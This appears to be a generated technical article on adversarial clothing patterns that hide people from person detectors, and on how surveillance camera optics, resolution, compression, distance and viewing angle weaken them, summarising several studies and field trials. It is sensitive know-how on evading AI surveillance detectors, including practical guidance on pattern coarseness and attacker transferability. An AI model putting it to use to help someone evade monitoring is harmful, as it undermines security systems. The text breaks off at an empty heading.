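# How surveillance camera imaging weakens adversarial clothing patterns

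## Adversarial patterns and the path from scene to detector

An adversarial pattern is a print whose colours and shapes are computed to make a vision model give a wrong output. Patterns on clothing usually target a person detector, a model that draws a box around each person in an image, and are usually meant to keep it from drawing one around the wearer. Researchers have printed such patterns on cardboard, T-shirts and whole outfits, and in many of their photographs the detector does not detect the person.

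Most of those photographs come from a phone or a good camera a few metres from the wearer. A surveillance camera hangs higher and covers a wider scene, and its picture goes through several rounds of processing before a detector receives it. The imaging chain is everything that happens between the scene and the detector. Whether a pattern works in footage from a particular camera depends on how much of the pattern remains after that chain and on what the detector needs to find a person.

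### What a person detector returns

Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, write the detector's output for an image $x$ as a list, $f(x)=\{(B_n, Y_n, c_n)\}$, where $B_n$ holds the coordinates of the $n$-th box, $Y_n$ its label (such as "person" or "car") and $c_n$ a confidence score between 0 and 1. The raw list is long and usually has several overlapping boxes for the same person. The software therefore drops every box that scores below a threshold, often about 0.5, and then applies non-maximum suppression, which keeps only the higher-scoring box where two overlap heavily.

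The detector therefore misses a person when no box on them scores above the threshold. The pattern can cause this without removing every trace of a human shape, and how far it must lower the score depends on the person's score in plain clothes. Someone who scores 0.92 is much harder to hide than someone who scores 0.55, and a small, dark or blurred figure may score near the threshold even without a pattern.

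The main results discussed below use thresholds from 0.001 to 0.7, so a person with a score of 0.6 counts as found in some studies and hidden in another.

### Computing a pattern against the detector

Printed patches were first used against image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) made a sticker that, when placed on a table, led a classifier to label the scene a toaster with 99% confidence. Patches against person detection started with *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019). Earlier attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which all look alike, whereas people differ in clothes, size and pose, and a body has no fixed spot for a sticker.

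The three researchers, at KU Leuven in Belgium, ran the detector YOLOv2 over the INRIA set, a public collection of photographs of full-length pedestrians, to get a box for each person. They pasted a square of random colours at the same place relative to every box, ran the detector on the altered photographs, and calculated back through the network how a small change to each pixel of the square would change the resulting scores. That calculation gives the gradient. Gradient descent leaves the network unchanged and shifts every pixel of the square a little in the direction that lowers the score, repeating this over many batches of photographs.

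Left to itself, this procedure can produce a pattern that no printer can reproduce and no camera can resolve. Thys and colleagues therefore minimised a sum of three terms:

$$L=\alpha L_{nps}+\beta L_{tv}+L_{obj}$$

$L_{obj}$ is the highest objectness score in the image, objectness being YOLOv2's estimate that a box contains any object at all. $L_{nps}$, the non-printability score, adds up how far each pixel's colour lies from the nearest colour that a printer can produce. $L_{tv}$, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

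$$L_{tv}=\sum_{\text{pixels}}\sqrt{d^2+r^2}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a pixel and the one below it, and $r$ the difference between that pixel and the one to its right. The sum is small for smooth areas and large for speckle. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, a survey, give the reason for it: a camera may fail to record extreme differences between adjacent pixels. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from trial and error.

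On the INRIA test photographs, at a threshold of 0.4, the best square cut recall, the share of people found, from 100% to 26.46%. A square made to lower only the "person" class score left recall at 77.58%. Lowering the product of the two scores brought recall to 39.31%, and one of the squares made that way looked like a teddy bear and was labelled as one by the detector. A square of random noise brought recall to 87.14%, so covering part of the body lowered recall by about 13 points on its own.

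Those percentages from the founding work on fooling surveillance cameras all come from squares pasted into photographs by software. For the physical test, the team printed the pattern at about 40 by 40 cm, held it in front of the body and filmed it. They reported that it worked quite well as long as the holder kept it in the right position, but they gave no success rate.

A printed pattern looks different in every frame, and Thys and colleagues allowed for this by rotating the square up to 20 degrees either way, rescaling it, adding noise and altering its brightness and contrast at random before each pasting. The general method behind this is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced for classifiers. For a patch that should hide people, the objective reads:

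$$p^{*}=\arg\min_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;t\sim T}\Big[\max_{n}\,c_n\big(A(p,x,t)\big)\Big]$$

- $p$ is the pattern and $p^{*}$ the one that the search ends with.
- $x$ is a photograph with a person in it, drawn from a collection $D$.
- $t$ is one random change (a size, an angle, a brightness, some noise), drawn from a chosen range of changes $T$.
- $A(p,x,t)$ is the photograph after the software has applied the change $t$ to the pattern and pasted it on the person.
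- $c_n$ is the score of the $n$-th person box, and $\max_n$ picks the highest of them.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all those photographs and changes.

The software can't compute that average exactly, so at each step it averages over a few new, randomly drawn changes instead. The method also works on real objects. Athalye and colleagues photographed a 3D-printed turtle 100 times from many viewpoints, and the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs. A printed baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labelled as one in 59 of 100.

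How well this works depends heavily on $T$. Athalye and colleagues concede that capturing the true range of physical effects would require modelling all of physics, so they optimise over an approximation and hope that it is close enough. They also found that a wider range generally requires a stronger, more visible perturbation. The typical transformations that Guesmi and colleagues tabulate are rotation, cropping, perspective, scale, noise, brightness and contrast. This set omits motion blur, video compression and grey night images, which is one reason why random transformations fall short on surveillance footage.

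### The stages between scene and detector

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, describe a physical attack as two crossings: from a digital file to a print, and from the print back to a digital image. Their complaint is that earlier work took care over the first and ignored the second. The second crossing is the imaging chain, and in a surveillance system it has these stages, in this order:

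1. Viewing geometry: the distance, the camera's height and the wearer's pose fix how many pixels the print can cover and how far it tilts away from the lens.
2. Lens: the glass, often together with a filter that blurs slightly to prevent false stripes, spreads each point of the scene over a small spot.
3. Exposure: the shutter lets in light for a certain time, and anything that moves during that time smears.
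4. Sensor: each cell of the chip averages the light that falls on it and adds some noise.
5. Image processing: the image signal processor (ISP) turns the raw readings into a colour picture by filling in missing colours, removing noise, correcting the white balance and often sharpening.
6. Compression: an encoder splits the picture into brightness and colour parts and throws away fine detail to save bandwidth.
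7. Decoding: a recorder or server rebuilds the frames from what the encoder kept.
8. Resizing: software shrinks each frame to the fixed size that the detector accepts, often 640 pixels wide.

If the detector runs inside the camera, the sixth and seventh stages may be absent. This description of the early stages follows *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which also models how haze shifts the colours of distant objects towards the colour of the sky.

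No stage can recover detail that an earlier stage removed. Sharpening can exaggerate a remaining edge, but it cannot restore a stripe that the sensor averaged away. To work, a pattern must still lower the detector's score after passing through all eight stages.

The calculations use an example camera that records 1920 by 1080 pixels, has a horizontal field of view of 90 degrees and hangs 4 m above the ground. A person walks across its view in a shirt with a print 40 cm wide, the same width as the Leuven board. The detector takes input 640 pixels wide, so resizing the frame in the last stage alone reduces it to 640 by 360, turning every nine recorded pixels into one.

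Judging a claimed pattern for a given camera means estimating what reaches the detector and comparing it with what the pattern was tuned for. Finding out what it was tuned for is mostly a matter of reading which photographs, sizes, angles and random changes were used, and which camera was used in the physical test. Yan and colleagues printed a 24 cm square and tested it at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, calling the last of these far range. A print at chest height, say 1.4 m above the ground, is always at least 2.6 m from the example camera, even when the walker is directly beneath it, so their physical test covers no position this walker can take. This mismatch does not prove that the pattern fails, since a pattern may generalise beyond its test, but the published rate has no bearing on the example camera.

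### Two ways to count success

The published figure is nearly always an attack success rate, and papers define it in two ways. Wei and colleagues use

$$\text{ASR}_1 = 1-\frac{\text{people detected with the pattern}}{\text{people detected without it}}$$

while Cheng and colleagues use

$$\text{ASR}_2 = 1-\frac{\text{people detected with the pattern}}{\text{all people present}}$$

The difference lies in the people whom the detector would have missed in any clothes. $\text{ASR}_1$ leaves them out. $\text{ASR}_2$ credits them to the pattern. Suppose that 100 frames each show one person, at three distances, and that the pattern always removes 60% of the detections that a plain shirt would have produced. The numbers here are invented for the arithmetic:

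| Distance | Found in plain shirt | Found with pattern | ASR₁ | ASR₂ | ASR₂ of the plain shirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 95 | 38 | 60% | 62% | 5% |
| Middle | 60 | 24 | 60% | 76% | 40% |
| Far | 10 | 4 | 60% | 96% | 90% |

The pattern is equally effective in each row, yet its $\text{ASR}_2$ rises from 62% to 96%, only because the detector itself fails more often. In the last row, an ordinary shirt would have an $\text{ASR}_2$ of 90%. $\text{ASR}_1$ is also imprecise in that row because it is computed from only ten detections, so one frame more or less changes it by ten points.

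Real studies show the same effect on a smaller scale. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, sewed insulating squares into a coat and filmed it at 3, 5 and 7 m with a thermal infrared camera, which records body heat. They used the second definition, dividing the number of undetected people by the number of all annotated people. The coat scored 80.11% indoors and 76.85% outdoors, but ordinary clothing already scored 7.12% and 8.38%. Correcting for that baseline gives about 79% and 75%. The choice of definition hardly matters at such short range, but it starts to matter near the limit of the detector's range. Cheng and colleagues found that none of their models detected pedestrians reliably beyond about 41 m, so they stopped testing there and tested normal clothing as well as the pattern. Normal clothing scored close to zero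 in front and back views, so using the second definition distorts those results little.

Thys and colleagues used the detector's own boxes on the unaltered photographs as ground truth, so the baseline was 100% and people the detector missed in those photographs were not counted. Their recall of 26.46% therefore corresponds to an $\text{ASR}_1$ of about 74%, but $\text{ASR}_2$ is unknown.

Some papers instead report average precision, which summarizes how well a detector finds people without raising false alarms. It can also mislead, because a pattern that produces many spurious boxes lowers it without hiding anybody. In the unaltered-image condition of Wei and colleagues' digital test, a rival patch called T-SEA lowered average precision to 21.2%, while their own patch lowered it to 37.7%. But T-SEA hid only 44.5% of people, compared with 54.4% for their patch.

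All of these rates also count single images, whereas a surveillance system receives a stream of them. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, point out that these systems usually link detections over time, so a person lost in one frame may be detected again in the next. At 25 frames a second, a walker in view for ten seconds appears in 250 frames, and if the pattern succeeds in 90% of them, the detector still finds the walker in 25.

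Every stage that damages the pattern also damages the image of the person. A blurred, noisy night frame can leave the print unrecognisable and the wearer undetected, and a test that films only the patterned shirt would count this as a success for the pattern. Separating the two effects requires footage of the same person on the same walk in plain clothes, with the same camera and detector settings. A third walk in a shirt with a random print of the same size would show how much of the remaining effect comes from the computed pattern. Cheng and colleagues measured 4% to 19% for random patches across seven detectors.

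## Resolution and distance

The camera's datasheet, the distance and the detector's input size are enough to calculate how many pixels a print covers, first in the recorded frame and then in the detector's input. These calculations show which parts of a pattern cannot reach the detector, but experiments are needed to determine whether the remaining parts still hide the wearer.

### Pixels per metre

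At distance $d$, a camera with a horizontal field of view $\theta$ covers a strip of the scene $2d\tan(\theta/2)$ metres wide. It spreads its $W$ columns of pixels over that strip, so the pixel density, in pixels per metre, is

$$\rho=\frac{W}{2\,d\,\tan(\theta/2)}$$

For the example camera, $W=1920$ and $\theta=90°$. Since $\tan 45°=1$, the formula reduces to $\rho=960/d$, which gives 96 pixels per metre at 10 m and 48 at 20 m. Shrinking the frame to 640 pixels wide divides both figures by three, to 32 and 16.

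| Distance | Recorded pixels per metre | Pixels per metre at 640 input | 40 cm print, recorded | 40 cm print at 640 input | 1.7 m person at 640 input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 192 | 64 | 77 px wide | 26 px wide | 109 px tall |
| 10 m | 96 | 32 | 38 px | 13 px | 54 px |
| 20 m | 48 | 16 | 19 px | 6 px | 27 px |
| 30 m | 32 | 11 | 13 px | 4 px | 18 px |
| 40 m | 24 | 8 | 10 px | 3 px | 14 px |

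The print shrinks in both height and width in the image, so its pixel count falls with the square of the distance. A square print has about 160 pixels in the detector's input at 10 m and about 40 at 20 m. These are upper limits because they assume the print directly faces the lens, and any tilt makes it appear narrower.

The formula uses the distance from the lens, but people usually quote distance along the ground. The walker's chest is 2.6 m below the example camera, so at 10 m along the ground it is 10.3 m from the lens, and the difference hardly matters. At 3 m along the ground, the chest is 4 m from the lens, a third farther than the quoted distance.

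The field of view matters as much as the pixel count. With a 30-degree lens, the example camera would record 179 pixels per metre at 20 m, almost as many as it records at 5 m with the 90-degree lens. A statement that a pattern "works at 20 m" therefore means little without the field of view and the image width.

### Which details of a print vanish

A row of pixels can record a repeating pattern only if each repeat, one dark stripe and one light stripe, spans at least two pixels. The shortest repeat a camera can record is therefore $2/\rho$ metres. For the example camera's detector input, that is 6.25 cm at 10 m and 12.5 cm at 20 m. A 40 cm print has room for about six of these repeats at 10 m and three at 20 m.

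If the lens and sensor average the light before the camera samples it, a black-and-white check too fine for the camera to resolve turns into flat grey. Without that averaging, the samples fall on arbitrary points of the check and form a coarser pattern that was never on the shirt, the moiré familiar from photographs of striped ties. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) describes the averaging as colour mixing and notes that it happens both when software shrinks an image and when the wearer walks away from the camera.

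The loss starts well before the limit. If each pixel averages over a width $w$ of cloth, a smoothly varying stripe pattern with repeat length $p$ keeps the fraction

$$C=\left|\frac{\sin(\pi w/p)}{\pi w/p}\right|$$

of its contrast. With four pixels to a repeat, 90% remains. With two pixels, 64% remains, and with one pixel nothing does. Near the limit, the result also depends on how the stripes line up with the pixel grid. Hard-edged stripes exactly one pixel wide come out black and white when they match the grid, and uniformly grey when they sit half a pixel off. A walking person drifts across the grid, so such a pattern flickers from frame to frame.

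The patch that Cheng and colleagues tested in the field had 200 by 133 elements on a 72 by 50 cm sheet, so each element was under 4 mm wide. At 10 m, one pixel of the example detector's input covers 31 mm of cloth, or about eight elements in each direction. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used a coarser pattern, making clothes from 25 mm squares. One such square fills one pixel of the detector's input at 8 m, and beyond that its colour starts to mix with its neighbours'. In the recorded frame, this mixing starts beyond 24 m.

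Broad areas of colour remain visible at the greatest distances. At 20 m the detector can still receive a dark upper half and a light lower half, or a few blobs at least as wide as a hand. Colour boundaries degrade more than brightness boundaries because most video compression halves the colour resolution. Researchers call this coarse layout the low frequencies of the pattern and the texture its high frequencies. The maximum range of a pattern that depends on texture can be calculated, but the same calculation is not enough to determine the range of a pattern that depends on coarse layout.

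### The detector's input size

A camera with more pixels does not by itself help a pattern to survive. Suppose that a 3840-pixel camera replaces the example camera, with the same lens. It records 96 pixels per metre at 20 m instead of 48, but if the software still shrinks the whole frame to 640 pixels, the detector receives 16 pixels per metre as before. The detector's input size is therefore as important as the camera's, and it is often harder to find out. These are the figures for the example camera with the walker at 20 m:

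| Detector input | Pixels per metre | 40 cm print | 1.7 m person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frame at 416 pixels | 10 | 4 px wide | 18 px tall |
| Whole frame at 640 pixels | 16 | 6 px | 27 px |
| Whole frame at 1280 pixels | 32 | 13 px | 54 px |
| Full-size tiles cut from the frame | 48 | 19 px | 82 px |

In the last row, the software cuts the frame into overlapping tiles and runs the detector on each, which takes more computing time but discards no pixels. A larger input gives the detector more detail of both the pattern and the person, so it can raise or lower the attack's success rate. For very small figures, the lack of detail on the person matters more. Many YOLO detectors make their finest predictions on a grid with one cell for every 8 by 8 input pixels. At an input size of 640 pixels, the walker at 20 m is little more than three cells tall, and the print is smaller than one cell.

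The method used to shrink the image also affects how the pattern looks. When the width and height are reduced by a factor of exactly three, some software averages all nine recorded pixels that fall on each new one. Plain bilinear interpolation, a common default, blends only the four pixels nearest to a sampling point. At this reduction that point normally falls on the centre pixel of the nine, so the software keeps that pixel and ignores the other eight. Fine texture that the camera recorded can then become false coarse detail instead of averaging to grey. A pattern tuned with one method can therefore look different under the other, even if the pixel counts are the same.

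Patterns also depend on the size of the photographs on which researchers tune them. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect. Most patches are tuned on the INRIA photographs, which average 631 by 647 pixels, so a 640-pixel detector barely shrinks them, and the people in them fill much of the picture. Images from driving datasets are 1,233 to 1,920 pixels wide, and people take up a much smaller share of them. Patches tuned on the INRIA photographs did poorly on these larger images.

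Their remedy was to place half of the training photographs on an empty canvas of 1920 by 1920 pixels. The person keeps the same number of pixels but becomes small relative to the frame, whereas enlarging the photograph would have enlarged the person too. A patch tuned on YOLOv2 had an average success rate of 48% over seven driving datasets, up from 36% for T-SEA, the earlier method they built on. They also changed the loss function, so the padding accounts for only part of the 12-point gain. All of these figures come from patches that software pasted into images.

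Cao and colleagues also counted success more strictly than most, requiring that no predicted box touch the person at all. Under the usual rule, a person counts as hidden unless a predicted box overlaps the true one by at least half (the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together), so someone whose upper body alone gets a box counts as hidden. Their rule is looser for images with several people, which count as successes if just one person goes undetected. For a surveillance system, the stricter overlap rule is usually more sensible, because a box around half a person still raises an alarm.

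### Pixel-density classes in IEC 62676-4

Surveillance planners already work with pixel density. IEC 62676-4, the international standard for planning video surveillance, divides it into classes by what a viewer should be able to make out. The current text is the second edition, IEC's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2025), which replaced the 2014 edition in October 2025. The camera maker Axis lists seven classes in its white paper *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2025* (2026). The last two columns below give the greatest distance at which the example camera meets each class.

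| Class | Pixels per metre | What a viewer can make out | Recorded frame | 640-pixel input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overview | 20 | whether something moves | 48 m | 16 m |
| Outline | 40 | direction of movement | 24 m | 8 m |
| Discern | 80 | person, vehicle or animal | 12 m | 4 m |
| Perceive | 125 | movements, no personal features | 7.7 m | 2.6 m |
| Characterize | 250 | type of person, gait, behaviour | 3.8 m | 1.3 m |
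| Validate | 500 | whether it is a known person | 1.9 m | 0.6 m |
| Scrutinize | 1500 | identity with high certainty | 0.6 m | 0.2 m |

The example camera never reaches the two highest classes, since it hangs more than 2 m above most people's heads.

The classes are based on the number of pixels across a face, which the model takes to be 16 cm wide. Axis warns that they apply to human viewers and that software analysis needs other definitions, so a class cannot predict whether a detector will find somebody or whether a pattern will hide them. The class is still useful for judging a pattern because site plans often state it when they do not state the lens. If a plan specifies "Discern" at a gate, the camera records at least 80 pixels per metre there, and a 40 cm print is at least 32 pixels wide before any resizing.

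What a given pixel density means in a camera plan depends on which edition of IEC 62676-4 the plan follows. The 2014 edition had a class called "identify" at 250 pixels per metre, according to Euro Security's *New release of IEC 62676-4*. In the new edition, 250 pixels per metre is enough only to characterize a person, and confirming a known person requires 500. Axis's planning software still uses the 2014 names.

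### How ordinary patterns fade

Tests of patterns that were not designed for distance mostly agree with the arithmetic. The physical test in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a benchmark of patch defences, used 540 iPhone 16 Pro frames of a printed patch. The detector's average precision rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from 0 to 9 m, so the patch lost most of its effect within nine metres of a good phone camera. Zhu and colleagues found a similar limit for the insulated coat they filmed in thermal infrared. When they extended the frontal test to 10 m, the coat's success dropped quickly beyond 8 m, and they put this down to the smaller image of the pattern.

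Bagley and colleagues tried to slow the loss by making the pattern coarser. Their method divides the patch into superpixels, irregular areas of one flat colour with hard edges, and redraws them at every step of the optimisation. On the INRIA photographs, their best patch lowered YOLOv2's average precision to 16.3%, compared with 25.0% for the Leuven patch of 2019. Flattening a patch into superpixels after the optimisation gave 30.6%, so the coarseness has to be part of the optimisation. Patches with fewer than about 1,000 superpixels had little effect. On a square print, 1,000 superpixels means about 32 from side to side, and a 40 cm print spans at least 32 pixels of the example detector's input only when the walker is within 4 m. This is not a hard limit, because the 1,000 figure comes from one optimisation method.

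For the physical test, Bagley and colleagues showed the patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures of celebrities, in a laboratory with controlled light. This kept pose and position identical for every patch, which is not possible with people. Between 2 and 9 m, the coarser patches usually worked better than the older one. Every patch tended to become less effective as the camera moved back, though with large spikes in the other direction, which the team suggests were due to imaging losses and ambient light. The figures without patches also became harder to detect with distance. The team did not report physical results against detectors other than YOLOv2 because they were too weak.

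### Why a shrunken pattern is not a distant one

In their work on evasion at full distance, Cheng and colleagues suspected that these failures come more from how researchers optimise patterns than from distance itself. The usual optimisation represents a faraway person by shrinking the digital pattern to the person's size and pasting it in. Cheng and colleagues printed images, photographed them from 4 to 40 m and compared the photographs with shrunken copies. The photographs differed more from the copies as distance grew, so the optimisation had been using images that no camera would capture. They name three causes of this mismatch.

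Air is the first. Haze scatters light out of the line of sight and adds skylight to it, so a colour $I_0$ on the shirt arrives as

$$I_d=I_0\,e^{-\beta d}+P_{sky}\left(1-e^{-\beta d}\right)$$

where $P_{sky}$ is the colour of the sky and $\beta$ grows with moisture and dust. Subtracting the equation for one colour from that for another shows that the difference between them shrinks by the factor $e^{-\beta d}$. Haze therefore lowers the contrast of every part of the print, whatever its size.

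The second cause is blur in the camera. The anti-aliasing filter and the sensor cells blur the image over a fixed distance on the chip. As the wearer moves away, the image of the print shrinks, so the blur covers a growing share of it. A simulation must blur the full-size pattern, with a kernel that grows in proportion to the distance, before shrinking it. Shrinking it first would introduce false detail that later blurring could not correct.

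The third cause is the adjustments that cameras apply to make pictures look better. The simulation has eight, including brightness, saturation, sharpening, contrast and colour temperature.

The simulation has 15 adjustable parameters by the team's count: five for the air, two for the blur and one for each adjustment, though a few adjustments use two or three numbers. So few parameters need little data. The team fitted them to photographs of 45 printed images, taken at seven distances over five days, and checked the result on nine other images. The simulation's error stayed at about 0.11 at every distance. The error for plain shrinking rose from about 0.11 to 0.16, and seven small neural networks, each trained for one distance, did no better. Removing the adjustments, then also the camera blur, then also the air raised the average error to 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14, so each contributes a little.

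### One pattern for near and far

A second difficulty, found with a better simulation, is that the coarse layout that works best far from the camera differs from the one that works best nearby. Up close, the optimisation can use both texture and layout, but far away only the layout is left. In simulation, two patterns optimised for all distances at once, from different random starts, averaged 56% and 43%. One did better near the camera and the other did better far from it.

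Cheng and colleagues resolved the conflict by using long distances to optimise the coarse layout and short distances to adjust mostly the texture. Their optimisation works on smaller pieces of the pattern when the simulated person is near, and a second stage penalises changes to the layout found in the first. With both techniques, the simulated average rose to 73%.

A single pattern can work over a wide range of distances despite the sampling limit. As the wearer walks away, the camera stops resolving the texture, as the calculation predicts, and the pattern then works through its layout.

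### Trials from 3.5 to 41 m

In three field trials, volunteers held 72 by 50 cm panels in front of them at 3.5, 6, 12, 18, 24, 32 and 41 m from the camera. Each trial used a different person and place, with about 30 images per distance. The trials used the rear camera of a Xiaomi phone and the YOLOv5 detector. A person counted as found if a predicted box scored above 0.5 and overlapped the true box by half.

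Averaged over the seven distances, the new patch had a success rate of 74%, compared with 42% for T-SEA and 19% for a patch designed to look natural. A patch made with the ordinary method, which its inventors had developed for T-shirts, reached 22%. Adding the distance simulation to this method raised the rate to 65%, and adding the division between layout and texture raised it to 74%. With two other phones, the success rates were 68% and 72%, so the pattern did not depend on the particular camera for which the team had fitted the simulation, at least among phones.

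Using stronger random changes in expectation over transformation does not do the same job. When Cheng and colleagues multiplied the random variation in colour and noise by three and by ten, the average fell from 22% to 10% and 8% respectively. Random noise does not resemble the blur and fading of a distant print, and the extra variation only forces the pattern to work under conditions that never occur. A claim that a pattern is robust because it was made with very strong random changes therefore deserves some suspicion.

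Further trials at eight intermediate distances show how success varied. These trials are the most informative part of the study for anyone with a particular camera in mind.

| Distance | New patch | Random patch | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 m | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 m | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| 21 m | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| 28 m | 97% | 15% | 0% |
| 38 m | 73% | 1% | 2% |
| 45 m | 65% | 20% | 29% |
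| 50 m | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The 76% average includes the last two rows, 45 and 50 m, where the detector misses many or nearly all people even without the patch. Excluding them lowers the average only to about 74%. At 45 m, however, the 65% corresponds to only about half of the people the detector would otherwise have found, and the 100% at 50 m is meaningless. The patch worked best between 15 and 28 m and hid fewer than half of the people at 5 and 9 m. This reverses the usual decline with distance, so a test confined to short range would have underrated the patch.

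Clothing gave similar results. With the pattern repeated over a shirt and trousers, the attack's average success rate was 76% in front and back views, against 37% for an earlier all-over pattern. From the side it was 61%, 15 points above the earlier pattern. These figures depend on how much a box must overlap the person to count as a detection. When Cheng and colleagues counted any box that touched the person, the 76% on YOLOv5 fell to 38%. The pattern contained small shapes that looked vaguely like people, and the detector drew boxes around those. Clothes made for two other detectors had no such shapes, and their success rates barely changed.

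The patch tuned on YOLOv5 affected other detectors much less. It reached 26% on Faster R-CNN, 29% and 34% on two versions of Mask R-CNN, 34% on RetinaNet, 49% on YOLOv8 and 63% on Deformable DETR. A second patch, optimised against both versions of Mask R-CNN, reached 75% to 87% on the five detectors not used to optimise it. Not knowing which detector is in use therefore hinders an attacker less than the first patch's results suggest.

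The study's limits mostly concern the camera. The panels had more than twice the area of a 40 cm square, and the volunteers held them up. The images came from phones, which usually have better optics and far more pixels than a surveillance camera. The distances are all in metres, and a result at a given distance does not carry over from one camera to another. For example, a phone that takes pictures 4,000 pixels wide with a 70-degree field of view would record about $2860/d$ pixels per metre at $d$ metres, three times the example camera's density. A trial at 41 m with that phone would resemble one at 14 m with the example camera. If the software shrinks both pictures to 640 pixels wide, the phone's advantage drops to a factor of 1.4, and 41 m corresponds to about 29 m. The trials stopped at 41 m, beyond which most of the detectors found fewer than 60% of people in ordinary clothes.

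### Distance tests on surveillance equipment

Training at several sizes has since become common, though often over a narrow range. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a method for making camouflage clothing meant to hide people from drones, rendered the wearer at 30%, 35%, 40% and 45% of the original size during optimisation. In simulation, this raised success against Faster R-CNN from 59% to 93%. The largest size is only 1.5 times the smallest, the same change as when a person walks from 15 m to 10 m from a camera. A person who walks from 20 m to 5 m from the example camera quadruples in size.

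The test closest to the example camera is in *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026). It used a Hikvision surveillance camera with 1920 by 1080 pixels and a field of view of 87.6 degrees, at a height of 5 m outdoors. The subject walked from 5 to 30 m away, in good and in poor light. At 30 m this camera records about 33 pixels per metre, practically the same as the example camera. The pattern covered about 85% of the body, and the team optimised different versions against different detectors.

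In good light, people in ordinary clothes remained detectable throughout each detector's normal range. YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 mostly scored people in the patterned clothes below 0.5, and YOLOv5 detected them only occasionally. Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR still detected them fairly reliably at close range, but less so at medium and long range. Poor light shortened the normal range by 2 to 5 m, and the patterned clothes shortened it further. Huang and colleagues attribute the decline with distance to the smaller number of pixels on the person, which leaves the detector with a weaker signal that the pattern can suppress more easily.

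So distance can help a pattern as well as destroy it, if the pattern is large and coarse enough to survive. This is the best evidence so far that low pixel density alone does not protect a fixed surveillance camera. The evidence is weaker for a single print, because a full-body garment has many times the area of a 40 cm panel. Huang and colleagues also plot individual scores without giving a success rate for each distance, and they describe the garment as effective up to 40 m, although the walks ended at 30 m.

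Their simulations suggest that the choice of detector matters at least as much. They tested the garment optimised against YOLOv2 on newer models, at an input size they chose. YOLOv8n still detected 64% of the people, YOLOv10n detected 67%, and YOLOv12n, the most recent of the three, detected 92%.

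## Camera height, viewing angle and moving cloth

The pixel counts so far assume a flat print that directly faces the lens. But a surveillance camera views the print from above, the wearer turns, and the cloth folds with every step. Each of these removes part of the pattern before it reaches the sensor.

### Looking down on a print

If the camera hangs at height $H$, the chest is at height $h$ and the walker is $D$ metres away along the ground, the camera looks down on the chest at the angle

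$$\alpha=\arctan\left(\frac{H-h}{D}\right)$$

A print that hangs vertically keeps its full width in the image but only $\cos\alpha$ of its height, where $\alpha$ is the angle at which the camera looks down at it. With the middle of the print at 1.3 m, the example camera looks down at 42 degrees when the walker is 3 m away, and the print keeps 0.74 of its height. At 10 m, the angle is 15 degrees and the print keeps 0.97 of its height.

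The distance from the lens, $r=\sqrt{D^2+(H-h)^2}$, shrinks the print as well. The example detector's input has $320/r$ pixels per metre and $\cos\alpha=D/r$, so a print $s$ metres tall near the middle of the picture has a height in pixels of

$$p=\frac{320\,s\,D}{D^2+(H-h)^2}$$

| Distance along the ground | Downward angle | Height kept | 40 cm print at 640 input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 53° | 0.60 | 38 px wide, 23 px tall |
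| 3 m | 42° | 0.74 | 32 × 24 px |
| 5 m | 28° | 0.88 | 23 × 20 px |
| 10 m | 15° | 0.97 | 12 × 12 px |
| 20 m | 8° | 0.99 | 6 × 6 px |

The height $p$ peaks where $D=H-h$, which for the example camera is 2.7 m, at an angle of 45 degrees. Closer in, the tilt shrinks the print's image more than the shorter distance enlarges it, and farther out the print gets smaller. The detector therefore never receives this print more than 24 pixels tall while the walker stands upright. The same camera mounted 6 m up would cap it at 14 pixels, and one mounted 2.5 m up at 53, so a low indoor camera preserves a pattern much better than a street camera with the same datasheet.

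At close range the wearer's head can also hide part of the print. A chin that juts 10 cm beyond the plane of the shirt hides a strip $10\tan\alpha$ centimetres tall below it. The strip is 9 cm tall at 3 m and less than 3 cm at 10 m. If the print starts right under the chin, 9 cm is nearly a quarter of it.

Huang and colleagues found in simulation that a steep viewing angle weakens the pattern. They had also filmed patterned clothes with a Hikvision camera. In the simulation, they moved a virtual camera over the wearer in an arc of 10 m radius, from straight ahead (0 degrees) to directly overhead (90 degrees) and down behind. Their garment hid the wearer in nearly all frames up to 60 degrees, but its success fell to about 57% between 80 and 90 degrees. They attributed the drop to foreshortening and to the head and upper body blocking the view of the torso, where the most effective part of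 the pattern was. Some older textures that cover the garment more evenly stayed above about 75% at those angles, because they were still visible on the shoulders.

The near-perfect figure up to 60 degrees deserves caution because, in a second simulator with the camera fixed at 60 degrees and 8 to 12 m away, five versions of the same garment succeeded in only 29% to 46% of sunny images, compared with 6% for plain clothes. Quoted angles also depend on which part of the body they are measured to. Huang and colleagues report angles of 9.5 to 45 degrees for their outdoor films, which matches the angle from a 5 m mount down to the walker's feet. Measured to the chest, 1.3 m above the ground, the angles are about 7 to 37 degrees.

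### When the wearer turns

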